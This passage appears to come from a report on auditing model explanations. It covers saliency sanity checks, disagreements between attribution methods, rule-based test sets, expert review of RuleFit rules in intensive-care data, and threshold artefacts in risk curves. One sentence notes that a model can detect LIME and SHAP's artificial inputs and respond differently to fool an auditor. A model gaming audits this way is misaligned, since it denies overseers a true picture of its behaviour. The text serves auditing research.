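Experts usually cannot spot an unfaithful explanation by looking at it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without access to any model. An edge detector run on a photograph of a bird will highlight the bird, and a reviewer could easily take this as evidence that the classifier was using the right part of the picture.

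Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests, which many researchers have since adopted. The model parameter test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the saliency map changes. The data test shuffles the labels in the training set, trains a new network until it has memorised over 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of the properly trained network. A map that reflects what a model has learned should change a good deal in both tests. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stayed the same after the diagnoses were randomised, it could not have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

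Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation, which produces sharper pictures by discarding negative values as it works back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided Backpropagation, failed too.

Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient × input, gave a mixed result. Both multiply a gradient by the input, or by the input's difference from a blank image, so the original image tends to remain visible in the map. The bird's outline was still visible after the team randomised many layers, but the rank correlation between old and new maps, counting positive and negative values separately, fell to about zero almost immediately. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also notes this gap between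 measurements and appearance. An auditor who judged the test's outcome by eye could reach the wrong conclusion.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the failures came from the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight it. They call the task a confounder because it determines both what the model learns and which images the method has to explain.

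Yona and Greenfeld built tasks for which the correct saliency map was known. In one, they paired an image that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. After training, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, whereas maps from a random network highlighted both images. In another, they cut off the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to identify the cut ones. Guided Backpropagation again gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. They concluded that the original tests may be too weak to show which method is better.

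Their objection is a good reason not to reject a method for every task because it failed on one. But if an auditor finds that the maps of the trained and random networks look the same for the images under review, the experts cannot learn from those maps what this model has learned, whether the fault lies with the method or the images. The test is therefore still worth running on each new model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to models that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer version to a newer kind of image classifier. Passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the model somehow, not that it is correct.

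### When explanation methods conflict

Comparing two explanation methods may not show whether either is faithful, because methods often conflict. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and nearly all thought the raw scores were not comparable between methods.

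The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Suppose one method ranks age, blood pressure and asthma as the top three features, with only asthma lowering the risk, while another ranks age, asthma and blood pressure, with all three raising it. Feature agreement is 3/3, because the features are the same. Rank agreement is 1/3, because only age has the same position. Sign agreement is 2/3, because asthma's direction differs, and that difference may matter most in an audit.

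They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For a network that used seven features to predict defendants' risk scores for reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs had a negative rank correlation on multiple cases. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked larger patches similarly (rank correlation 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had almost no correlation on individual pixels (0.001).

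Some of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. For example, if a model calculates 2a + b, and a is 0.1 and b is 3, the gradient scores are 2 and 1, so a ranks first. Multiplying each score by its input gives 0.2 and 3, so b ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures sensitivity to a small change and gradient × input measures contribution to the total. This probably helps explain why, in the study, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups conflicted with each other. It also means that agreement between closely related methods is weak evidence that either is faithful.

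In a separate exercise, 25 people, mostly data scientists, engineers and graduate students, compared pairs of explanations for the reoffending model's predictions. When they thought two explanations conflicted, they chose the version of SHAP in 67% of the comparisons that included it, and gradient × input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons were about a method's theory or publication date, and 32% were about which explanation better matched intuition. In another 23%, they said they believed LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

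Auditors who pick whichever explanation looks most sensible will tend to remove the disagreements the audit is meant to find. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 of the participants said they met conflicting explanations in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report the first two groups together as 86%, but that figure is based on 14 people, none of whom took part as a domain expert. Auditors should choose a method in advance, according to what the experts need to judge, and keep it even if the results look odd.

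### Testing a model against a known rule

In most applications nobody knows the true reasons behind the labels, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Law is a partial exception, because the rule is often written down. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, propose a method that resembles unit testing in software. The auditors check the model's overall accuracy, then build a separate test set for each condition of the rule they want to examine and test the model on it. In each set, all the other conditions hold, so the correct answer depends only on the condition being tested.

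Steging and colleagues tried the method on the Dutch law that decides when someone must repair the damage caused by a wrongful act. Written as logic, the law has five conditions and ten yes-or-no features, which give 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on about a third of these were 98% to 99% accurate on ordinary test cases. On the test set dedicated to imputability, which concerns whether the law can attribute the act to the person, they scored 91% to 94%, while answering "yes" every time would score 87.5%. Steging and colleagues report that networks with three hidden layers wrongly predicted a duty to repair in 87.5% of the cases where the act was not imputable. The accuracy in their results implies a figure closer to 68%, but by either figure the networks had largely failed to learn the concept.

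In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij then tested whether SHAP and LIME would reveal this kind of fault. They used an invented welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant had to meet six conditions, which together used 12 features, and the team added 52 irrelevant features. One condition combined age with sex. Another required the applicant to live within 50 miles of the hospital if the spouse was an inpatient, but at least 50 miles away if the spouse was an outpatient. The team built dedicated test sets for these two conditions.

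| Training data | Ordinary test | Age and sex | Distance and type of patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 cases, each rejection for one reason only | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

In the ordinary data, rejected applicants usually failed several conditions at once, so a network could reach almost 99% accuracy using only four of the six. In data where each rejected applicant failed only one condition, the network had to learn all six.

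SHAP exposed the fault in the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases but not in the one trained on 50,000. In the first network, sex and type of patient were missing from the 20 most influential features, and distance ranked no higher than irrelevant features. In the second, distance and type of patient both ranked high, as a lawyer would expect, yet the network correctly applied the condition involving them in only 64% of the cases designed to test it. The 120 LIME explanations that the team examined did not contradict the SHAP results.

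The SHAP chart may have been faithful, since the network probably did use both features. But it did not show how the network combined them, and the calculation with age and blood pressure has the same weakness. A lawyer shown the chart would have approved the network even though it had not learned the rule. An expert's approval of a list of features therefore doesn't cover how the model reasons from them.

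Doctors can rarely write down a complete rule, but they can often supply part of one. For the pneumonia model, auditors could take real patient records, change only the asthma entry, and look at the predictions. This test needs no explanation method. Unlike failing a test based on a statute, failing this one shows only that the model's predictions conflict with the doctors' judgment.

### Explanations built from impossible inputs

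LIME alters a case and SHAP mixes it with others, so both can test a model on impossible inputs. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, studied this problem in models that classify records of network traffic as normal or as an attack. In these records, the longest packet cannot be shorter than the average packet, and flags that exist only in TCP, one of the internet's main protocols, must be zero in traffic that uses another protocol. A method that ignores these rules may create an impossible record, such as one that combines TCP flags with a different protocol, and base part of its explanation on the model's answer for that record.

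El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if two models give the same information on every valid record, an explanation method that consults only valid records gives both models the same explanation. A single influential query about an invalid record can break this guarantee. A security analyst might then object to behavior that could never affect real traffic. Someone could also exploit this reliance on invalid records, because a model can detect the artificial inputs of LIME and SHAP and respond to them differently, as El-Mahmoud and colleagues note. This is a particular concern for an outside auditor examining a developer's model.

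The team modified four explanation methods to respect the rules. Their version of LIME chooses a protocol, draws other settings from real records that use it, and fixes any remaining violations before running the model. They compared it with ordinary LIME in 12 comparisons, covering four datasets and three types of model. In six, ordinary LIME produced the same top features every time it ran, an overlap of 1.0, while the modified version averaged 0.575. In the other six, the modified version raised the average overlap from about 0.31 to 0.58. An explanation can therefore be perfectly repeatable because of how the method generates its inputs, so repeatability alone is poor evidence of faithfulness.

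They also measured faithfulness by replacing highly ranked features with average values and checking whether the model's score fell as the attributions implied. The result changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons. It is hard to say which version was right, because the replacement can create impossible records. The study did not test analysts or measure how often ordinary methods break the rules. It also changed the sampling and the repairs together, so the violations may not account for the whole difference. Even so, it gives auditors a good reason to ask experts for a list of impossible combinations when recording the expert reference. In hospital data, these might include a pregnant man or a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic.

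The same list helps with minimal sufficient sets. If the guarantee must hold for every conceivable patient, including impossible ones, the set may include a feature only to rule out the impossible patients. Sonna and Grastien cite work that uses known constraints to avoid this.

### Checks to pass before experts see an explanation

The auditors' technical staff can run these checks themselves, but they need the expert reviewers for the list of impossible inputs. A glass-box model needs few of these checks, though someone should still confirm that the curves come from the version in use. Written reasoning from a language model needs other tests, which "Finding disagreements in language models" describes. Experts may still miss a fault that a faithful explanation shows, and "How often experts detect faulty reasoning" covers the user studies with planted faults.

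| Check | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Compare the explanation's implied prediction with the model's | SHAP scores do not add up to the gap from the average prediction, or LIME's linear model predicts nearby cases badly |
| Repetition | Run the method again with new random samples and a different comparison group | The top features or their signs change |
| Randomisation | Randomise the model's weights, then separately retrain on shuffled labels, and measure the change as well as looking at it | The explanation stays much the same |
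| Valid inputs | Log every input the method feeds to the model and compare it with the experts' list of impossible combinations | Many inputs, or a few influential ones, could not occur |
| Intervention | Change high-ranked and low-ranked features to other realistic values | Changing the high-ranked features moves the prediction no more than changing the low-ranked ones |
| Second method | Compare with an unrelated method that measures a similar quantity | The signs or top features conflict, and differences in definition do not explain it |
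| Known rule | Build a dedicated test set for each part of the rule that experts can state | The explanation shows the right features, but the model fails the test set |

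## Finding disagreements in rules and risk curves

Experts can read a glass-box model directly, but auditors still have to show busy experts a hundred or more rules and pick out the few worth arguing about. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) introduces a way to do this and tests it on predictions of deaths in intensive care.

### Turning trees into questions for clinicians

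The records came from MIMIC-II, an earlier release of the hospital data that the coding experts examined in the Abstraction Alignment study. They cover 24,508 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. The team used 17 facts about each patient, such as age, type of admission and the worst heart rate of the first 24 hours, to predict death in hospital. A method called RuleFit built the model in three steps:

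1. Train gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
2. Turn each path through a tree into a rule by joining its conditions with "and", for example "age over 75, systolic blood pressure below 80 and coma score below 10".
3. Fit a logistic regression that takes the rules as its inputs, with a penalty (the LASSO) that sets most of the coefficients to exactly zero.

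The finished model is

log-odds of death = c₀ + Σ cₖrₖ,

where rₖ is 1 for a patient who meets rule k and 0 for everyone else. The penalty cut about 2,000 rules to 126, each with three to five variables. On the 30% of patients held back for testing, the model reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, against 67.3% for a random forest, a less readable model that had done best on these data in earlier work. Readability cost no accuracy here.

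Fifteen hospital and intensive-care clinicians in San Francisco, each paid $100, then rated all 126 rules on a website. The site presented the rules one at a time in random order. For each rule, it showed the subgroup's typical values and ranges, with those for all patients underneath. The clinicians rated how belonging to the subgroup would affect the risk of death, choosing one of five answers from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". They did not see how many patients in the subgroup had died. On average they took 41 minutes to rate the whole set, or about 20 seconds a rule.

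Clinicians may find these questions easier than making forecasts for single patients. Gennatas and colleagues note that earlier researchers had limited success collecting such forecasts. But a median with a range is an odd way to describe a group of people, and a clinician in a hurry could easily rate the typical patient and forget the rest. One subgroup, for example, had a median heart rate of 84 and a range from 0 to 106.

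### How delta rank works

Nobody can subtract a rating of 4.2 from a death rate of 19%, so the team compared ranks. It ranked the rules by the observed death rate of their subgroups, then by the clinicians' average rating, with 1 as the lowest risk each time. Delta rank is the first rank minus the second. A negative value means that the clinicians expected more deaths, relative to the other subgroups, than the records contained. (The paper's methods section subtracts in the opposite order, but its results use this one.)

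An invented example with five rules:

| Rule | Death rate | Rank by outcome | Average rating | Rank by clinicians | Delta rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 9% | 2 | 4.6 | 5 | −3 |
| C | 12% | 3 | 2.9 | 2 | +1 |
| D | 19% | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | +1 |
| E | 30% | 5 | 4.3 | 4 | +1 |

C, D and E are in the same order in the clinicians' ranking and in the records. They have a delta rank of +1 only because the clinicians placed B above them, so small values are weak evidence of disagreement. Ranks also don't show how much the death rates differ. If forty rules have death rates between 10% and 12%, a rule can move almost forty places on a difference of two percentage points, so it helps to print the death rates beside the ranks.

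The clinicians' ratings mostly matched the records. When the team sorted the rules into five groups by average rating, the death rate rose from each group to the next. The team then investigated the 5% of rules at each end of the delta rankings. The clinicians had rated the risk too high for six of these rules (delta ranks from −49 to −43) and too low for the other six (37 and above).

### Coma scores and breathing tubes

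One of the rules that the clinicians rated too high described patients with a fast heart rate, normal urea, good oxygen levels and a very low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale. The scale runs from 3 for an unresponsive patient to 15 for a fully responsive one, and a very low score normally means the patient is gravely ill. The clinicians rated the group accordingly, but it ranked 43 places lower by actual death rate.

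The cause was that MIMIC-II gave the lowest possible score to every intubated patient (one with a breathing tube in the windpipe), because staff cannot assess such a patient's responsiveness. The group that maintains the database confirmed this. MIMIC-II had no column for intubation, so Gennatas and colleagues reconstructed it from the later release, MIMIC-III. Of the 1,236 patients who had a score below 8 and no tube, 28% died, and these were the patients the clinicians had in mind. Of the 6,493 intubated patients, 19% died. Pooling the two groups gives a death rate of about 20%, which is roughly what a model would learn for a very low score.

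Three more of the overrated rules combined reduced coma scores with heart rates that were not especially fast. Gennatas and colleagues treat these as cases where clinicians overestimated the risk. But the three subgroups also included patients with the lowest scores, so the miscoding may also explain part of the gap there.

The same problem can arise in other databases. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) points out that staff sometimes record a heavily sedated patient's coma score as the minimum (3) and sometimes as the maximum, and that intensive-care units may differ in which they use. A model that learned what a score of 3 means in one unit could therefore make wrong predictions in another, even if the patients were identical.

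### Oxygen values that stood in for intubation

Two of the rules that the clinicians rated too low involved the oxygen ratio, which is the pressure of oxygen in a patient's arterial blood divided by the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A high ratio is a good sign, so the clinicians expected few deaths among patients who had one, but the records contained more deaths than they expected.

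The ratio was missing for 54% of patients. Before training, the team filled each gap with the average, 332.6, which is a common way to handle missing data. The two disputed rules cut the scale at about 337 and 342, just above the filled-in value. A cut there separates patients with a real and fairly good measurement from everyone with a filled-in value. Having a measurement at all was informative, because 60% of patients with one were intubated, compared with about 6% of those without.

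Among patients with an oxygen ratio above 337, 4.6% of those without a breathing tube died, as the clinicians expected, but 13% of the intubated patients died. Intubated patients made up about 60% of the group, so the overall rate should be near 0.6 × 13% + 0.4 × 4.6%, or 9.6%, which is close to the 10% that Gennatas and colleagues report for one of the rules. The model was using a good oxygen ratio partly as a sign of a breathing tube. Leaving out the intubation column had not removed that information from the data, since the team could predict intubation from the other inputs in MIMIC-III with 97% accuracy. Gennatas and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan with noticing earlier the danger of filling in missing values with averages.

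The oxygen ratio was also the most important variable in both a random forest's predictions and the clinicians' ratings. Auditors who compared only the two lists of important features would have found that they agreed at the top and stopped there. SHAP failed to reveal a similar problem in the benefit model for pensioners, which used the right feature but applied the wrong rule to it.

Intubation is a reasonable basis for predicting a higher risk, but the rules identify it only indirectly, through the cut at 337. That cut would pick out different people at a hospital that measured blood oxygen in more of its patients or filled in missing values with a different number. If a team can get the data, recording intubation directly seems better than deleting the rules.

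### Where the clinicians misjudged the risk

No such fault explained the other disputed rules. Four of them covered patients with high levels of urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys clear, or of bilirubin, which the liver clears. The clinicians ranked these subgroups well below where their death rates placed them. Published research had already linked both substances to mortality, so this looks like a real error by the clinicians, and a model is probably right to give the two blood tests more weight than they would.

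Two further rules described patients of about 74 and over, with a median age of 81, whose oxygen levels and kidney function were good. The clinicians ranked them 48 and 44 places too high. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that being over 80 does not automatically raise the risk of death in intensive care if the patient's body is otherwise functioning well, and they suggest investigating whether doctors' pessimism affects treatment. Their conclusion is plausible, but doctors decide which 81-year-olds go to intensive care and may choose the sturdier ones. The records would then be accurate for the patients on the ward, but we could infer little from them about old people with the same readings elsewhere.

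Twelve rules led to one miscoded variable, one hidden factor and two apparent errors of judgement. Delta rank found all four but did not show which was which. Nor did the direction of the disagreement, since there was a data fault at each end of the list. To find out, the team had to pull up the records, write to the people who kept the database and read the medical literature. "Deciding whether a disagreement is spurious or legitimate" sets out a general procedure for this.

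### What removing the disputed rules did to accuracy

Gennatas and colleagues also used delta rank to change the model automatically. In the "hard" version, they sorted the rules into five bands by the size of the disagreement, ignoring its direction, and retrained the model with the most disputed bands left out. The "soft" version keeps every rule but shrinks the disputed ones. It minimises

prediction loss + λ Σ (1 + γ·|Δₖ| / (sₖ + 4·s_max)) · cₖ²,

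where Δₖ is the delta rank of rule k, sₖ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings for it, and s_max is the largest such deviation. A large disagreement with the records increases the penalty. Disagreement among the clinicians reduces it a little, by at most 20%. With γ at zero, the clinicians' opinions have no effect.

The team trained on 70% of MIMIC-II and tested on three sets of patients. The first was the remaining 30%. The second was the MIMIC-II patients with values from MIMIC-III, whose maintainers had rebuilt many of the tables from the raw data. The third was new patients from 2008 to 2012.

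On the held-back 30%, every removal of rules lowered the AUC. This is unsurprising, since RuleFit had picked the rules because they predicted deaths in similar data, and the miscoded scores were in both the training and held-back data. On the rebuilt tables and the new patients, removing the most disputed rules raised the AUC. The rebuilding had changed the distributions of some variables, such as heart rate, so rules that depended on quirks of the old tables were no longer useful. The smaller models also needed less data. With only the rules in the two least disputed bands, performance on the MIMIC-III data levelled off at around 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for the full set. When the team both trained and tested on MIMIC-III, the advantage disappeared.

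When only the least disputed band was left, 53 of the 126 rules, performance on the outside data fell. Gennatas and colleagues attribute this to oversimplification. It probably also fell because filtering by delta rank assumes the clinicians are right in every disagreement. The filter discards the urea and bilirubin rules along with the oxygen rules, although the clinicians seem to have been wrong about urea and bilirubin. The early gain suggests that the most disputed rules did more harm than good in this dataset, but it doesn't show that the clinicians were right about any particular rule.

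It is hard to decide from one dataset how many rules to remove. Cross-validation on the original records will favor removing none, for the same reason that a random test sample could not expose the asthma rule. Gennatas and colleagues, whose patients all came from one hospital, say that a proper application needs a separate validation set, ideally from another institution. It would also help to remove the same number of rules at random as a control, because a smaller model sometimes performs better on new data regardless of which rules were removed.

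### A second trial, on children with breathing tubes

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise in paediatric intensive care, where the question was when doctors could safely take out a child's breathing tube. If they do it too early, the tube has to go back in, and if they wait, the ventilator can injure the lungs. Gennatas is an author of both papers, so the teams overlap.

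The data covered 1,436 intubations of 1,092 children in two units, divided into four-hour windows, 56,378 in all. For each window, the model predicted whether the child would be off the tube 12 hours later and not need it again within 48 hours. RuleFit kept 46 of 96 rules. Twenty-five clinicians, including senior doctors, trainees, nurses and respiratory therapists, rated each subgroup's chance of success, taking a median of 20 minutes. Their ratings accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the observed success rates (R² = 0.66).

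Digitale and colleagues divided each delta rank (the model's rank minus the experts') by the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings, so that a disagreement counted for more when the clinicians agreed with each other. The model ranked one rule 17 and the experts ranked it 32, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so the score was about −37. Another rule had a wider gap, with ranks of 11 and 33, but its standard deviation was 1.06, so its score was only about −21.

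The most discrepant rule had a model rank of 1, meaning the lowest chance of success of any subgroup, and an expert rank of 43 out of 46. With a deviation of 0.65, the score is (1 − 43) / 0.65, or about −65. The children in this subgroup had been intubated for exactly 12 hours, were a little less sedated than average, and had no recent note ruling out a trial of breathing on their own. The experts rated these children's chances of success between "somewhat higher" and "much higher" than average. In the training data, none of these windows ended in a successful extubation.

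The zero success rate the model had learned for this subgroup did not hold in new patients. It was 20% in the test set from the same unit and 40% in the other unit. If the true rate were 20%, ten windows would contain no success about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), whereas fifty windows almost never would. So either the subgroup was small and the zero was partly luck, or the children in the training years differed in some way that the rule left out, as Digitale and colleagues suggest. Selection makes luck more likely, because RuleFit searches many candidate rules for extreme groups and an accidental zero looks very extreme.

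The experts may even have been right about the direction. The dataset had 1,089 successful extubations, so if each counted in about one window, the average success rate was around 2%, far below 20% or 40%. It is less certain that their reasoning was right. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the 12-hour figure misled the experts. A clinician could take it as an excellent sign, thinking that other clinicians already considered the child ready after half a day, but it meant only that the child was on the tube at that hour.

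The experts also seem to have misjudged two subgroups of children with very long intubations, one with a median of 612 hours. They expected worse outcomes than the model predicted. Digitale and colleagues think the clinicians may have given duration too much weight, since most such children eventually come off the tube.

Removing the most discrepant rules changed the AUC as follows:

| Rules removed | Same unit | Other unit |
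|---|---|---|
| None | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| 1 | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| 3 | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 5 | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| 7 | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| 10 | 0.808 | 0.795 |
| 11 | 0.808 | 0.796 |

As with MIMIC, removing rules slightly worsened performance on the training population and improved it on outside patients, though the improvement shrank as more rules were removed. The largest improvement, with three rules removed, was only 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.013), which Digitale and colleagues say is unlikely to matter clinically. They had no separate dataset for choosing how many rules to remove, so the score of 0.799 is the best of several results on the same outside patients. Both units also belong to one academic health system.

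The outcome the model predicted also differed slightly from the one the experts were asked about. It counted every window without an extubation as a failure, including those in which nobody tried, so the model mostly learned when doctors choose to remove a tube. The survey asked the experts about the chance of *successful* extubation. This difference could explain some of their disagreement with the model. This time the review found no major fault in the data.

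### Experts who rewrite the rules

Experts can also edit rules instead of just voting on them. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built an early-warning system from second-by-second measurements of heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen in 1,702 intensive-care patients in Guangzhou. They extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest and used a LASSO to cut these to 389. Three clinicians scored each rule from 1 (poor alignment with clinical knowledge) to 3 (strong consistency). The team removed rules that had an average score of 1 and were also among the least accurate third.

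This test is less strict than delta rank because it keeps implausible rules that predict well. It also explains only part of the pruning. The team removed 209 rules, leaving 180, but a test limited to the least accurate third could remove at most about 130. The team also excluded rules in which the same vital sign was both rising and falling, which presumably explains some of the other removals.

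Fifteen experts then looked at the patients who had set off each surviving rule, together with three hours of their vital signs, and proposed changed or additional conditions. They settled conflicts by majority vote, and software re-tuned the thresholds. On the hospital's own test patients, F1 rose from 0.52 with 389 rules to 0.56 with the expert version. The 0.56 should be read with some caution, because Wang and colleagues had also used those patients for tuning. On outside patients from MIMIC-III, the expert version scored 0.53 and the best-tuned random forest scored 0.48. This comparison can't separate the effect of the clinicians' knowledge from the effect of re-tuning the thresholds.

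The expert version scored higher but caught fewer emergencies and gave less warning. It caught 1,045 of 2,529 emergencies, with a median warning of 20 minutes, while the tuned forest caught 1,109, with a median of 40. Wang and colleagues suggest that experts' rules tend to be conservative, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more emergencies. One of the paper's affiliations is Mindray, which made the bedside monitors.

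The rules were also long, averaging nine conditions each. To make alerts readable, the team translated all 180 into nine descriptions such as "heart rate increase". A nurse can read such a description quickly, but it leaves out most of the rule's conditions, so she could agree with the description and still disagree with the rule. Shorter lists need no translation. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, medical experts read all seven rules of a small model directly. They judged six reasonable and useful, though they found a couple of those slightly too general.

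### Jumps at round numbers

Rules divide patients into groups. An additive model, like the 2015 pneumonia model, gives each variable a curve instead:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(creatinine) + …

Here f₂ is the curve for creatinine, another waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. A common surprise is a jump or bend at a round number. There is no particular biological reason for risk to change at 3.5 or 150, but doctors act at those values because they are thresholds in treatment guidelines.

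Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, explain such jumps with a simple model. Let U(x) be the risk of death without treatment at level x, T(x) the risk with treatment, and π(x) the share of patients who get it. As in the pneumonia records, the model learns an average over the care that patients received:

R(x) = π(x)·T(x) + (1 − π(x))·U(x).

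In an invented example, the risk at the threshold is 20% for untreated patients and 12% for treated ones, and doctors treat 10% of the patients just below the threshold and 90% of those just above. The learned risk then drops from 19.2% just below the threshold to 12.8% just above it. Sicker patients look safer because more of them are treated, even though nothing changes in the body at the threshold.

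If doctors started treatment exactly where T and U cross, the two risks would be equal there and the curve would have no cliff. A drop at a threshold therefore suggests that patients just short of it would also have benefited from treatment. When doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the curve shows a hump instead of a cliff.

MIMIC contains several risk curves in which treatment may explain a drop in risk. In the newest release, the risk of death rises with creatinine up to about 3.5 mg/dL, the cut-off in two widely used severity scores, and then falls. Use of continuous dialysis increases over the same range. For blood sodium, the risk rises above 145 mEq/L, as doctors would expect, but falls from 150, so that patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. Patients above 150 also receive more water and electrolytes. The treatment records support this explanation much more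 strongly than the curves alone could, but they don't rule out other differences between the patients.

Some jumps are harder to explain by treatment thresholds. In pneumonia records from 1989, the risk rises abruptly as systolic blood pressure falls below 80. Lengerich and colleagues take this as a sign of a protocol based on that threshold. But a helpful treatment that began at 80 should lower the risk below it, so the protocol may not fully explain the rise.

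Lengerich and colleagues use two statistical tests to search for these shapes automatically. For jumps, they compare how well the curve fits the data with the jump and with a straight line in its place. For bends, they look for points where the slope of the curve changes sign. Comparing releases of the same database over time also helps. The oldest MIMIC data show jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 that have smoothed out in later releases, which would be strange if the jumps reflected the biology of ageing.

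A rise at 80 persists in all three releases. This is compatible with Gennatas and colleagues' finding, from the same hospital's records, that clinicians overestimated the risk of patients over 80, because the curve and the survey make different comparisons. The curve compares an 80-year-old with a younger patient whose other readings are the same. Their survey compared a group of old patients in fairly good condition with everyone in intensive care, many of whom were much sicker. Auditors need to tell the experts which comparison a rule or curve makes.

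Agreement between a learned cut-off and a clinical guideline is hard to interpret. *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators* describes a method that learns formulas with explicit cut-offs, and compares these cut-offs with recognised clinical values for 13 features. Four were within 10% of the clinical value, three more were within 20%, and six were further off. A close match could mean that the cut-off marks where danger begins, or that it reflects a change in treatment that doctors make at that value.

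### Editing a curve

In an additive model, an expert can correct one curve without changing the others. Suppose the creatinine curve falls by 0.5 log-odds above 5 mg/dL and a kidney specialist flattens it. Predictions stay the same for patients at or below that level. For every patient above it, the correction adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 1.65 and raises a predicted risk of 10% to about 15%.

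GAM Changer, an open-source editor by Zijie Wang, Caruana and others, lets people make such changes by hand. The user can select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, or force it to keep rising. The software recalculates the model's accuracy, shows which patients the edit affects, and keeps a history of edits so the user can undo them. The list of affected patients is especially useful because an edit to the creatinine curve will mostly affect people with kidney disease.

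Like deleting a rule, a good edit to a risk curve will usually lower accuracy on held-back patients, so whether to make it depends on how the model will be used, as in the asthma case. The dip in risk at high creatinine can stay in a model that forecasts deaths under usual care, but not in one that helps decide who gets dialysis. Once edited, that part of the curve is based on the specialist's opinion instead of data, so the edit history should record who drew it and why.

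A model with fifty variables has fifty curves, and experts may tire before they reach an unusual one. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues had a language model read the curves first. They gave it each curve as text, one at a time, and asked it to identify anything that contradicted background knowledge and suggest possible reasons and repairs. In 2024, Bordt and colleagues extended the approach to answering experts' questions about a model and suggesting hypotheses.

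A language model complements the statistical tests because it can flag an effect with the wrong sign, even for a yes-or-no variable such as asthma, which has no jump or bend for a test to find. The asthma case is a poor example for judging this ability because it is so well known that it is probably in any large language model's training data. A language model also works from general medical knowledge, so it could miss a fault like the one in the coma scores, which came from how one hospital's database recorded patients with tubes. It is reasonable to let a language model choose which curves the experts see first, as long as they also see a few chosen at random from the rest.

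## Finding disagreements in image classifiers

An image classifier has no list of rules that auditors could send to clinicians. Software can draw a heat map for every image, but a reviewer who opens them one at a time will get through a few dozen and tend to remember the odd ones. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to score all the heat maps automatically, so that people can sort thousands of images and start with the worst mismatches.

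### Scoring heat maps against marked regions

Shared Interest compares two sets of pixels. G is the region that a person has marked as important, such as the outline of a mole, and S is the region that an attribution method picks out as important to the classifier. The software calculates three scores, each from 0 to 1:

- Overlap over union = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|. This measures how similar the two regions are.
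- Coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|. This is the share of the expert's region that the model's region covers.
- Share inside = |G ∩ S| / |S|. This is the share of the model's region that lies within the expert's.

Suppose the expert's region has 100 pixels, the model's has 50, and they have 40 in common. The union is 100 + 50 − 40 = 110 pixels, so overlap over union is 40/110, or 0.36. Coverage is 40/100, or 0.40, and the share inside is 40/50, or 0.80. If the heat map is faithful, the classifier relied on part of what the expert marked and on little else.

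Boggust and colleagues combined the scores with whether each prediction was right and found eight recurring patterns. The examples come from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

| Pattern | Prediction | Scores | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Right | High overlap | A trailer truck, with nearly the whole truck highlighted |
| Sufficient subset | Right | High share inside, low coverage | A tractor, with mainly a tyre highlighted |
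| Sufficient context | Right | Low overlap | A snowmobile, with the rider's helmet highlighted |
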